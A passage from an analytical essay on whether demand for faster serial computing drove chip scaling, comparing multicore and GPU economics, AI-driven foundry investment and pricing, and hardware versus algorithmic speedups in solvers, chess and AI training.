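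Even a program rewritten to use several cores may run only slightly faster on them. On an eight-core machine, the median command in the parallel version of Stata, a statistics program, ran 2.7 times as fast as on one core. Logistic regression, which splits easily into separate calculations, ran 6.5 times as fast. A time-series method called ARIMA, in which the calculations depend on one another, ran only 1.2 times as fast.

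Thompson compared the firms' total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour, capital and materials used to produce it. Before the first dual-core chips went on sale in 2005, firms with more parallel software were no more productive than the others. From then to 2007, productivity grew by 2.5 percentage points more in the third of firms with the most parallel software than in the third with the least. In a separate estimate, a firm whose software was one standard deviation more parallel was 1.5% more productive by 2007. The effect remained after Thompson allowed for different trends in each industry, and a test on the years before the switch showed no effect.

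The result is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the figures are preliminary. The ratings describe software at the time of the questionnaire, because people who tested an early version of it could not remember how parallel programs had been in 2004. The workplace scores also don't weight programs by their importance to the business. A gap of 2.5 points is large given that firms spent only about 4% of their revenue on information technology and dual-core chips had been available for two years. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law*, a 2023 public summary of the research, also reports that firms with unsuitable software benefited much less from later chips, but gives no numbers.

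If the effect is real, faster cores had been valuable to firms with ordinary software, largely because they saved the cost of rewriting it. The film studio DreamWorks went several years without automatic speed gains before it rewrote much of its animation code for multiple cores, which made the software 70% faster overall. An Intel employee told Thompson that before 2004, a firm would have rewritten its software for speed only if it was unwilling to wait a few years for faster processors.

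But a benefit to users is different from revenue for chipmakers. Thompson did not measure what firms paid for processors, or whether firms with serial software bought fewer once the gains shrank. For firms that already had parallel software, extra cores were a good enough substitute for a faster core.

### What the break implies for demand

The strong version of the claim, that demand for serial speed was the main driver of scaling, fits poorly with Intel's record from 2004 to 2014. Chipmakers plan factories and research years in advance, so scaling could have continued for a while after the original reason for paying for it had weakened, but ten years at an unchanged pace is too long for that to be the whole explanation. Either other customers were paying for density by then, or serial speed had never been the main reason for the spending.

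Serial speed kept improving after the break, though more slowly, at 17% a year on Flamm's figures, and denser chips helped. Designers used some of the extra transistors for larger caches and better branch prediction, so customers with serial work still had a reason to pay for smaller transistors. This is a fair defense of the strong version, but it is less persuasive because buyers waited longer than before to replace their machines.

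The stall in clock speeds is weak evidence of how much buyers wanted serial speed, and better evidence of what scaling needed. Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat, and demand could have stayed just as strong afterward. Another of Thompson's interviews supports this reading, since it indicates that neither Intel nor Microsoft had wanted to switch to multicore chips but physical limits forced them to.

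If serial demand was one of several drivers, we would expect prices to fall more slowly after serial speed gains shrank, because chipmakers would have had less revenue for each new generation. But rising manufacturing costs would also slow the fall in prices. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* puts the price of a single machine in a leading factory at close to $100 million. Weaker competition would slow it too, by letting Intel keep more of its savings. The timing somewhat favours these other explanations, since the declines in memory prices and foundry costs faltered around 2012, about eight years after clock speeds stalled. But a gradual loss of revenue could have taken years to affect prices, so the price record doesn't rule out a contribution from serial demand.

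The foundry GlobalFoundries is a clearer case of demand limiting progress. In August 2018 it abandoned its 7-nanometre technology and said that most of its customers had no plans to use it. Industry-wide demand for the 14- and 16-nanometre generation was half that for 28 nanometres, and the company thought demand for 7 nanometres might be only a quarter. Its customers designed many kinds of chips, and the high cost of designs and masks gave those with small production runs good reason to stay with older technology. Their decisions are evidence that scaling needs enough buyers, whatever those buyers want the chips for. GlobalFoundries' exit left Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC as the only companies developing more advanced technology for processors. Intel had predicted in 2012 that only these three would sell enough chips to pay for it.

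## Investment driven by graphics and AI

Intel kept shrinking transistors for ten years after gains in serial speed slowed, so customers who wanted something other than serial speed may already have been paying for density. Those customers were most likely people who wanted throughput, at first mostly for computer games and now for artificial intelligence. Their work splits into many calculations that can run at the same time, so extra transistors help them even when no single calculation gets faster.

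### How a graphics processor trades speed for throughput

A graphics processor, or GPU, works out the colours of millions of dots on a screen many times a second. One dot's colour seldom depends on its neighbour's. GPU designers therefore fill the chip with simple calculating units and leave out much of the circuitry that speeds up a single sequence of instructions. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel server processor with an Nvidia GPU:

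| | Intel Xeon E5-2690v4 | Nvidia P100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
| Clock speed | 2.6–3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 76.8 GB per second | 732 GB per second |
| Delay in reaching the nearest memory | 5–12 cycles | 80 cycles |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 3.9 trillion calculations a second for the P100 and at most 98 billion for the Xeon, a ratio of 40. But the P100 takes about 73 billionths of a second to fetch a number from its nearest memory, and the Xeon takes less than five. On a serial job, the P100 would use one of its 3,584 units and spend most of its time waiting for memory. Even without memory delays, a job needs between 66 and 89 independent calculations at a time before the P100 can beat a fully occupied Xeon.

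Real programs gain less than 40-fold. Gains in a list compiled by Nvidia range from 5-fold for a plasma simulation to more than 35-fold for AlexNet, which won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. AlexNet used deep learning, which adjusts a large network of simple numerical units until the network gives good answers. Most of the work is multiplying big tables of numbers, which divides up almost as easily as colouring dots.

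Gamers had already paid for the development of GPUs before neural networks came to use them. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes several attempts in the late 1980s and 1990s to build special machines for neural networks. They failed partly because there was no consumer market to cover the cost of developing them. GPUs had such a market, and nearly every PC contained one, but they were hard to program for anything except graphics until Nvidia and others produced special languages for that purpose.

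Deep learning soon brought in money of its own. Nvidia's revenue from data centres more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2017, and Thompson and Spanuth attribute about half of those sales to deep learning. Google designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), after calculating in 2013 that it would need to double its data-centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It put the gain from the TPU at the equivalent of seven years of Moore's law.

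### The scale of AI spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table gives their planned spending for the whole year, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
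| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–740 |

In three months these companies spent more than the $183 billion that Intel spent on research and factories from 2008 to 2017. The comparison overstates the investment in AI chips, because much of the money goes on buildings, power equipment and networks. The research group Epoch AI estimates that producing AI chips for the four largest designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, counting components and assembly but not the rest of the data centre.

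Some of this demand may not last. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the same week that demand still exceeded supply. Intel's customers gave similar signals in 1983, shortly before their orders collapsed, although none was spending on this scale.

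### When AI began paying for smaller transistors

AI spending came too late to explain why scaling continued after 2004. AlexNet appeared in 2012, and Nvidia's data-centre business was still small in 2015. Graphics is also a poor explanation for scaling in the early 2010s, when Nvidia and AMD stayed with 28-nanometre technology for five years because newer transistors were no cheaper for them.

Even in 2025, AI used a modest share of the most advanced transistors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic (processor silicon from the 3- to 5-nanometre generations). The same four companies used more than 90% of both high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly) and advanced packaging (which joins that memory to the processor). AI chip designers were short of memory and packaging that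 year, and their spending did more to expand those industries than to shrink transistors.

Before AI, smartphone sales paid for much of leading-edge chip manufacturing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Apple took nearly all of TSMC's early 3-nanometre production, and that smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 46% to 29% while high-performance computing rose from 36% to 58%. Phone buyers want long battery life and good cameras, but Apple's phone chips also hold the record for single-thread performance. Demand for serial speed in phones, rather than PCs, may therefore have funded part of the move to denser chips in the 2010s.

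AI became the main use for TSMC's 3-nanometre chips in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of that output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. This estimate is much higher than Epoch AI's partly because it covers a single generation of chips and includes networking chips and the ordinary processors inside AI servers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were also moving their AI chips to 3 nanometres at about the same time. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projects that Nvidia will provide 22% of TSMC's revenue in 2026 and Apple 18%, which would make Nvidia the largest customer.

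TSMC's third-quarter results fit these projections. High-performance computing made up 68% of revenue and smartphones 21%, as Zhang (张) reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期* (2026). High-performance computing includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers, so 68% is an upper limit on AI's share.

### More factories, but not a faster schedule

TSMC was slow at first to respond to the AI boom that began in late 2022. Chiam and colleagues note that its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC (2026) reports that it spent $40.9 billion that year and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five.

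Most of this investment adds capacity, and a second 3-nanometre factory produces transistors of the same size as the first. Investment advances hardware scaling only if it brings the next generation sooner or makes it possible at all. Record demand has not obviously sped up the arrival of new generations. TSMC began selling 3-nanometre chips in 2023, and its 2-nanometre chips first made up a sizeable share of revenue, 8%, in the third quarter of 2026. The gap is about three years, although the two dates mark slightly different stages. That is longer than the two years between Intel's generations from 2002 to 2014, but shorter than Intel's wait for 10 nanometres, which lasted more than five years.

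Investment driven by graphics and AI may have made the schedule for new chip generations safer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on a call in October that more customers were helping to develop the generation after 2 nanometres than had for 2 nanometres at the same stage. *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a report on the call, gives 2028 as the planned start of volume production. TSMC does not have the shortage of customers that led GlobalFoundries to give up at 7 nanometres.

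### Higher prices now, lower costs later

So far the boom has made many components dearer:

- TSMC planned to raise prices for advanced wafers by 5% to 10% in 2027 and to charge another 10% to 15% for extra high-performance capacity, according to a July report that Shilov (2026) covers in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*.
- By November the possible increase had grown to 20%, and some customers faced paying in advance, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).
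- The company was also considering a 20% increase for advanced packaging, as Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.
- The price of renting Nvidia's Hopper chips by the hour was rising in March, Chiam and colleagues found, although the chips were almost two generations old.

The rise in rents on old chips is the most unusual of these. An old processor normally loses value as better ones appear, which is why Goettler and Gordon's PC buyers could expect to gain by waiting. When rents rise instead, a customer with a fixed budget gets less computing than before, even as engineers design better chips.

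Through memory, the shortage has also affected people who have no interest in AI. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 10% less ordinary memory and gains only about a third as many gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory as it lost. Chiam and colleagues describe prices of ordinary memory as "skyrocketing". They expected higher memory prices to make phones more expensive and cut phone sales by 10% or more. In 2026 gamers, offices and scientists, who had once shared the cost of better chips, were competing with AI companies for capacity at the same factories.

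These prices are a poor guide to what chips cost to produce. TSMC's gross margin in the third quarter was 66.4%, so it spent about $34 on production for every $100 of sales. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a small fall in that margin to early production of 2-nanometre chips. With a margin so high, TSMC could raise prices regardless of its costs because customers had no other supplier. A more expensive wafer can also make computing cheaper. If a wafer costs 20% more but its chips do twice as much work, each calculation costs 40% less.

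New factories should eventually ease the shortage. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years, because it has to put up buildings before it can install machines. One of the 3-nanometre factories it added in response to demand will not start volume production until 2028. In Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), spending on AI pays for research that makes hardware more efficient, while "adjustment costs" make it expensive to expand production quickly. The model assumes that research spending has this effect, so its results cannot confirm it.

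Price trends before the AI boom give a rough idea of how much AI demand might lower costs. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, which means the cost of a calculation fell by about 29% a year. In Coyle and Hampton's figures for graphics chips, the cost fell at almost the same rate until 2015, then more slowly, by 17% a year, until 2022. Deep learning took off during the later period, so rapid growth in demand did not speed up the decline in their data, though it may have kept the decline from slowing further.

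Both series understate the gains for AI because neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, which lets designers use numbers with fewer digits and fit more calculations into the same silicon. Pilz and colleagues report that this and similar specialisation, which did not require smaller transistors, added up to another tenfold improvement.

The AI researcher Lennart Heim expects hardware to get better first and cheaper afterwards. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* explains how the forecaster Ajeya Cotra arrived at a 144-fold improvement in price-performance over about 20 years. More efficient transistors contribute a factor of three, and chip designs suited to deep learning contribute six. The remaining factor of eight comes from savings that become possible when designs change more slowly, such as spreading research costs over more years of sales. Cotra considered the hardware forecast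 probably the least informed part of the work. If the proportions are roughly right, though, large demand can greatly reduce the cost of AI computing with little help from hardware scaling.

### The price of a fast answer

AI has also revived demand for low latency. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An output of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second and 100 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second.

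The work within each token is highly parallel, and the usual bottleneck is memory. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose the parameters fill 10 gigabytes and the chip can read 1,000 gigabytes a second. One user then gets at most 100 tokens a second, and most of the calculating units sit idle. If the chip serves several users together, it can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for everybody. It also has to read a separate record of each user's text, say 0.1 gigabytes. With N users, each one receives

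tokens per second = 1,000 / (10 + 0.1N)

The table assumes that the chip costs $2 an hour and that reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

| Users served together | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | $5.61 |
| 20 | 83 | 1,667 | $0.33 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | $0.11 |

Serving 100 users together makes each token about 50 times cheaper than serving one, but every user waits about twice as long. To offer faster answers, an operator has to serve fewer users at once and give up some of that saving. Going from 100 users to 20 makes answers 67% faster but triples the cost of producing them.

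Even a lone user of this chip could not get 1,000 tokens a second. To reach that speed, the operator would have to split the model across ten or more chips that read their parts of it in parallel, and the chips would lose some time exchanging results for every token. Another solution is to store the parameters in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster but holds less per chip. The American companies Cerebras and Groq built processors this way.

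A premium for faster answers is closer to a price for serial speed than anything in the PC market, because the customer gets the same words sooner. But it does not directly measure how much the customer would be willing to pay, since the operator in the example would have to charge three times as much for answers that arrive 67% faster just to recover its costs. Flamm made the same point about the prices of fast processors.

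The money also buys different hardware than it did in 2000, when a faster PC had a core that ran any sequence of instructions sooner. Customers who pay for faster tokens are paying mostly for memory bandwidth and fast links between chips. Operators can also avoid part of the serial work by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check those guesses in parallel, a method much like branch prediction. Language models therefore only partly support the claim about demand, because customers want serial work done faster but a faster processor core is a small part of what they are buying.

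### AI agents and ordinary processors

AI agents do need conventional processors. An agent that writes software has a model produce code, compiles and tests it, and returns the results to the model. The model runs on AI chips, but the compiler and many of the tests run on a conventional processor. Chiam and colleagues report that coordinating such work, along with preparing data and training models by trial and error, is raising demand for conventional processors and slowly increasing their number per GPU. Memory per conventional processor in Nvidia's AI servers has also grown, from 512 gigabytes to 1,536 in the newest design.

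Much of this is demand for throughput, since a company running 1,000 agents can give each its own core. But faster models make core speed more valuable. Suppose an agent spends 60 seconds generating text and 20 seconds waiting for tests that run on one core. If the model generates text ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 80 seconds to 26, and the tests' share of it rises from 25% to 77%. Doubling the core's speed would then save 38% of the cycle instead of 12.5%. By Amdahl's law, each improvement in AI chips increases the share of time spent on work they cannot speed up.

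Chipmakers could respond to demand for faster serial computation by investing more in fast cores, which would support the claim that this demand drives hardware scaling and cost decline. For now, factory capacity limits that response. If AI takes 86% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues project, little will be left for phones and conventional processors outside AI servers. Some of those chips will move to 2 nanometres, while others may stay on sale longer because their designers can't get enough wafers for a replacement.

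### Whether the slowdown created the demand

Demand for parallel computing may partly result from slower serial progress, as the writer Cory Doctorow suggested in Boing Boing's *The bubbles in VR, cryptocurrency and machine learning* (2020). Doctorow had predicted 15 years earlier that computers would get "wider" when they stopped getting faster. Small improvements in manufacturing can make an existing processor cheaper, but making a much faster one takes a breakthrough. A programmer whose parallel job is slightly too expensive can therefore wait for processors to get cheaper, but waiting helps much less with a serial job. Over time, programmers and investors would come to prefer problems that can easily be split among processors.

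Virtual reality, cryptocurrency mining and machine learning all fit that description, and all attracted investors after gains in serial speed had slowed. Doctorow acknowledged that this could be a coincidence and gave other reasons for each boom. He ends the essay by asking what programs people would use if a $1,000 processor had kept doubling in power every 18 months but nobody had mass-produced $100 processors a tenth as fast.

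Hooker argues that the available hardware influences which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it suits existing machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the methods behind deep learning by the end of the 1980s, and some had already argued that it would need massive parallelism. But the processors of the time handled only a few instructions at once and fetched all their data from memory through a narrow channel, which made large networks impractical. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

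The same process can hold back newer ideas. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on conventional processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, whose designers concentrated on multiplying tables of numbers. A new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so companies build for methods that already have paying users. An idea that runs badly on GPUs may also be a poor one, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

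If Doctorow and Hooker are right, heavy investment after 2004 is weaker evidence against the strong version of the claim. Demand for faster serial computation could have funded scaling for as long as engineers could meet it, and the industry could then have encouraged parallel uses because it could still serve those. Otellini's 2004 speech, which listed things ordinary people might do with several cores, reads like an attempt to encourage such uses.

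The slowdown cannot have created all of this demand, since gamers were buying GPUs while serial speed was still rising quickly. Faster cores would not have quickly removed the advantage of GPUs either. If conventional processors had kept improving by 52% a year, they would have needed about eight and a half years to close the 35-fold gap on AlexNet, even if GPUs had not improved. At the 21% a year that Preshing measured after 2004, they would have needed almost 19. Anyone designing software for neural networks had good reason to switch to GPUs at either rate, but much less reason to wait at the slower one.

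## Hardware and algorithmic gains compared

Programmers can finish a computation sooner by using a faster machine or through algorithmic progress, which means finding a method that reaches the same result in fewer steps. A better method can shorten a serial job on the computer a customer already owns. If better methods brought gains as large as those from faster processors, customers with serial work depended less on chipmakers than the claim about demand assumes.

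To compare the two, researchers keep the task fixed and split the total speedup:

total speedup = hardware factor × algorithm factor

The hardware factor is the speedup from running the old program on the new machine instead of the old one. The algorithm factor is the further speedup from replacing the old program with the new one on the new machine. Suppose a job took 60 hours in 2001. The same program takes three hours on a 2020 computer, a factor of 20, and a newer program on that computer takes 20 minutes, a factor of nine. The total speedup is the product of the two factors, 180.

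### A 43-million-fold speedup

The best-known example comes from linear programming, a way of finding the cheapest or most profitable plan when costs and limits are all proportional to the quantities involved. A refinery can use it to decide how much of each fuel to make. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that one planning problem ran 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988, enough to cut a job of 82 years to about a minute. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 (about ten doublings) to faster processors and about 43,000 (about 15 doublings) to better algorithms.

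The council concluded that in many areas, gains from algorithms had far exceeded gains from processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that its only evidence was linear programming, which may not be typical. The problem it chose may also not be typical of linear programming. The mathematician Robert Bixby studied many linear programming problems over nearly the same years and estimated that algorithms and processors had each contributed a speedup of about 1,000 times. The algorithmic speedup in the council's example was 43 times as large.

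Large problems also tend to show larger gains. Between 1997 and 2001, the average speedup from better algorithms was 2.3 across 677 linear programming problems, but over 20 for those with more than 500,000 constraints. Someone who picks one large, difficult problem after the fact will usually find more progress than a typical user experienced.

### Old and new solvers on the same computer

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues used a much wider set of problems. They ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer and, for each problem, compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. To measure how much the hardware contributed, they ran an old solver on 33 problems, using both the modern computer and an 870-megahertz Pentium III. The modern machine was 21 times as fast on average, with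 a range from 16 to nearly 47.

They also tested integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. An airline can't assign 2.4 planes to a route, for example.

| Type of problem | Hardware factor | Algorithm factor | Total speedup | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20 | 9 | 180 | 12% |
| Integer programming | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 22% |

The hardware factor measures almost only serial speed, because the old solver used one core on both machines. A 20-fold gain over about 20 years is 16% a year, which is consistent with the historical growth in single-thread performance. The algorithm factor includes some gain from parallel hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight cores, while most of the old ones could use only one.

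The average speedup for integer programming covers only the 105 problems, out of 339, that both generations of solvers could solve within 24 hours. In the newest of the three problem collections, 149 of 240 problems were too hard for any old solver to finish in that time, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. The speedup on these problems can't be calculated because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. If unsolved problems are counted as taking exactly the time limit, the average speedup for the collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues could raise the figure above 8,000 by adding a penalty for each failure.

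This probably explains much of the disagreement between published figures. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that, with hardware held fixed, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 integer problems, a gain of almost 700,000 times. Another study that Koch and colleagues cite found a gain of only 68 times between 1991 and 2007 on a set of nearly the same size. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), puts the combined gain from algorithms and hardware since the early 2000s between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

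An integer solver typically ignores the whole-number rule at first. If the answer is 2.4 planes, it splits the problem into one case with at most two planes and another with at least three, and it may have to split those again. Separate cases can run on separate cores, but most new techniques work by cutting the number of cases, which leaves fewer to run in parallel. On one problem, the old solver examined 28,354 cases in 32 hours on the Pentium III, while a new solver on the modern computer examined one case in less than three seconds.

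With fewer cases, there is less work to share among cores, and the first linear program, which is harder to divide, takes up a larger part of the remaining time. Of the 13 problems that took the new solvers more than half an hour, four ran fastest on a single core. Koch and colleagues observe that hardware and algorithms reinforce each other less than they used to, because chipmakers now mainly add cores. Better algorithms can therefore give customers more reason to want a fast core. Graphics processors may reduce that need. None of the leading solvers used them in 2020, but according to the 2026 survey, programmers are using them increasingly effectively for linear programs.

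### The time leap experiment

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares hardware and algorithmic progress on Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. The experiment compared new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III to old solvers on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

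| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. All six solvers used a single core, so the hardware gains came mainly from serial speed and memory. The formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and researchers had often used them to tune solvers, which probably favoured the newer solvers.

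The share of the progress credited to hardware also depends on which improvement is counted first. On average, old solvers on the old computer solved 53 formulas, and new solvers on the new computer solved 191, a gain of 138. Replacing the computer first adds 27 and then replacing the solver adds 111, so hardware gets 20% of the credit. In the opposite order, the new solver adds 41 and the new computer adds 97, so hardware gets 70%. Averaging over both orders gives hardware 45%. Much of the gain required both improvements together, so we can't use these data to credit that part to either one.

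### Progress across textbook algorithms

Solvers are an unusual case because companies have paid for decades of work on them. For a broader sample, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They considered only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and they counted a new method as an improvement only if it reduced the growth in the number of steps as the problem gets larger, in the worst case. The size of an improvement for a problem with n items is

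improvement = steps in the old method / steps in the new method

One of their examples is the maximum subarray problem, finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method in 1977 took about n³ steps. Later methods took n², then n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that takes n. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n² cuts the number of steps by a factor of a million, and going from n³ to n cuts it by a factor of a trillion. That averages a 93% improvement per year from 1977 to 2019, although all of it came in the first five years.

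The comparison with hardware uses SPEC's integer benchmark from 1978 to 2017, so it is mostly a comparison with single-thread performance.

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

For the median algorithm family, algorithmic gains exceed hardware gains only when problems reach about a trillion items. Around half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Some of these already had the best possible method, and others may have attracted little research or may still be too hard to solve at any useful size.

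At the other extreme, 14% of algorithm families improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a polynomial-time method replaced an exponential-time one. For example, the straightforward way to build an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up data quickly, takes exponential time. Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ for n items in 1971. If the first method takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to handle 100 items with it and a millisecond with Knuth's, a gain no chipmaker could have supplied.

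Sherry and Thompson's measure leaves out much practical progress. It excludes methods that save memory or spread the same work over several processors. It also counts a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, because large worst cases remain impractical to solve. Every known method for SAT and integer programming is exponential in the worst case, so the measure would not include the gains that Koch and Fichte found. Research on textbook problems has also slowed. Computer scientists improved 34% of the families then known in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades.

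### When a better exponent makes no difference

Counting only the growth in steps can also exaggerate progress. A method that takes 1,000n steps is slower than one that takes n² until n exceeds 1,000. Sherry and Thompson checked whether newer methods tend to have larger constants, like the 1,000 here. In the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the number of steps for the first and last methods, including the constants made almost no difference to the measured improvement. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception. The constants in the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of any of them.

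*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowers the exponent for one well-known problem by so little that even a modest constant would cancel the gain. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the usual methods take about n² steps. Theorists had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent, and used that assumption to argue that many other methods were close to the best possible. The new result refutes the assumption, but the exponent falls only from 2 to 1.9992, so the improvement is

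n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a list of a billion numbers, the speedup is about 1.7%. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 32 years for the old method, and the new exponent would save about six months. If each step of the new method took 2% longer, it would save nothing. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new exponent made the search twice as fast. The theoretical importance of a new algorithm is therefore a poor guide to whether it can replace a faster processor.

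### Chess, weather forecasts and other applications

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers SAT, chess, Go, factoring large numbers, integer programming and machine learning. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that Grace found gains from algorithms to be roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. AI Impacts has low confidence in that range. Progress in SAT competitions was only 5% to 15% a year, but retrospective studies found much faster progress on problems researchers chose afterwards. Integer programming, where some algorithms doubled in speed every year, also drew attention partly because of its rapid progress.

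In chess, Grace credited hardware with about half of the improvement. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave computing power a much larger role. They compared the Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength, of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power those programs used. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

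That 88% probably includes some algorithmic progress. Programs improved over the same decades in which computers became more powerful, so a comparison of ratings with computing power alone can count algorithmic gains as hardware gains. Experience curves have the same problem. The Deep Blue team, which built the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, separately estimated that a tenfold increase in speed was worth about 200 rating points. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, which by that estimate accounts for about 28 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year, or three-quarters. But a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, with far less computing power than Deep Blue.

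Thompson and colleagues also studied Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement across the five fields. In each field, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. Each tenfold increase, for example, makes a three-day temperature forecast about a third of a degree more accurate. Users in these fields therefore have a strong reason to want cheaper computing, regardless of how much algorithms improve.

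Most hardware gains did not need faster serial computation. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue did about 20 years earlier. Thompson and colleagues attribute a factor of about 100 to better chips and a factor of about 75 to using more chips.

### Algorithmic progress in AI

For neural networks, researchers usually measure how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, gives a factor of about 11 over seven years.

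Epoch AI found that the same approach can give rates of algorithmic progress that differ about tenfold depending on the performance level chosen, because early models could reach an easy target with a little more computation but might need an enormous amount for a hard one. Using about a hundred image recognition models, it estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, with an uncertainty range of four to 25 months. Averaging over the different orders in which improvements could be made, as in the SAT example, it attributed about 45% of progress to algorithms, 45% to more computation and 10% to more data.

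Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations behind that gain. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, extrapolated the results to larger models, and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. The rest may come from better data, many minor innovations or errors in either estimate.

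Estimates published since then differ even more. The table gives the factor by which the computation needed falls each year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Training, with the same data and model size | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training, from innovations they could identify | 2.1 |
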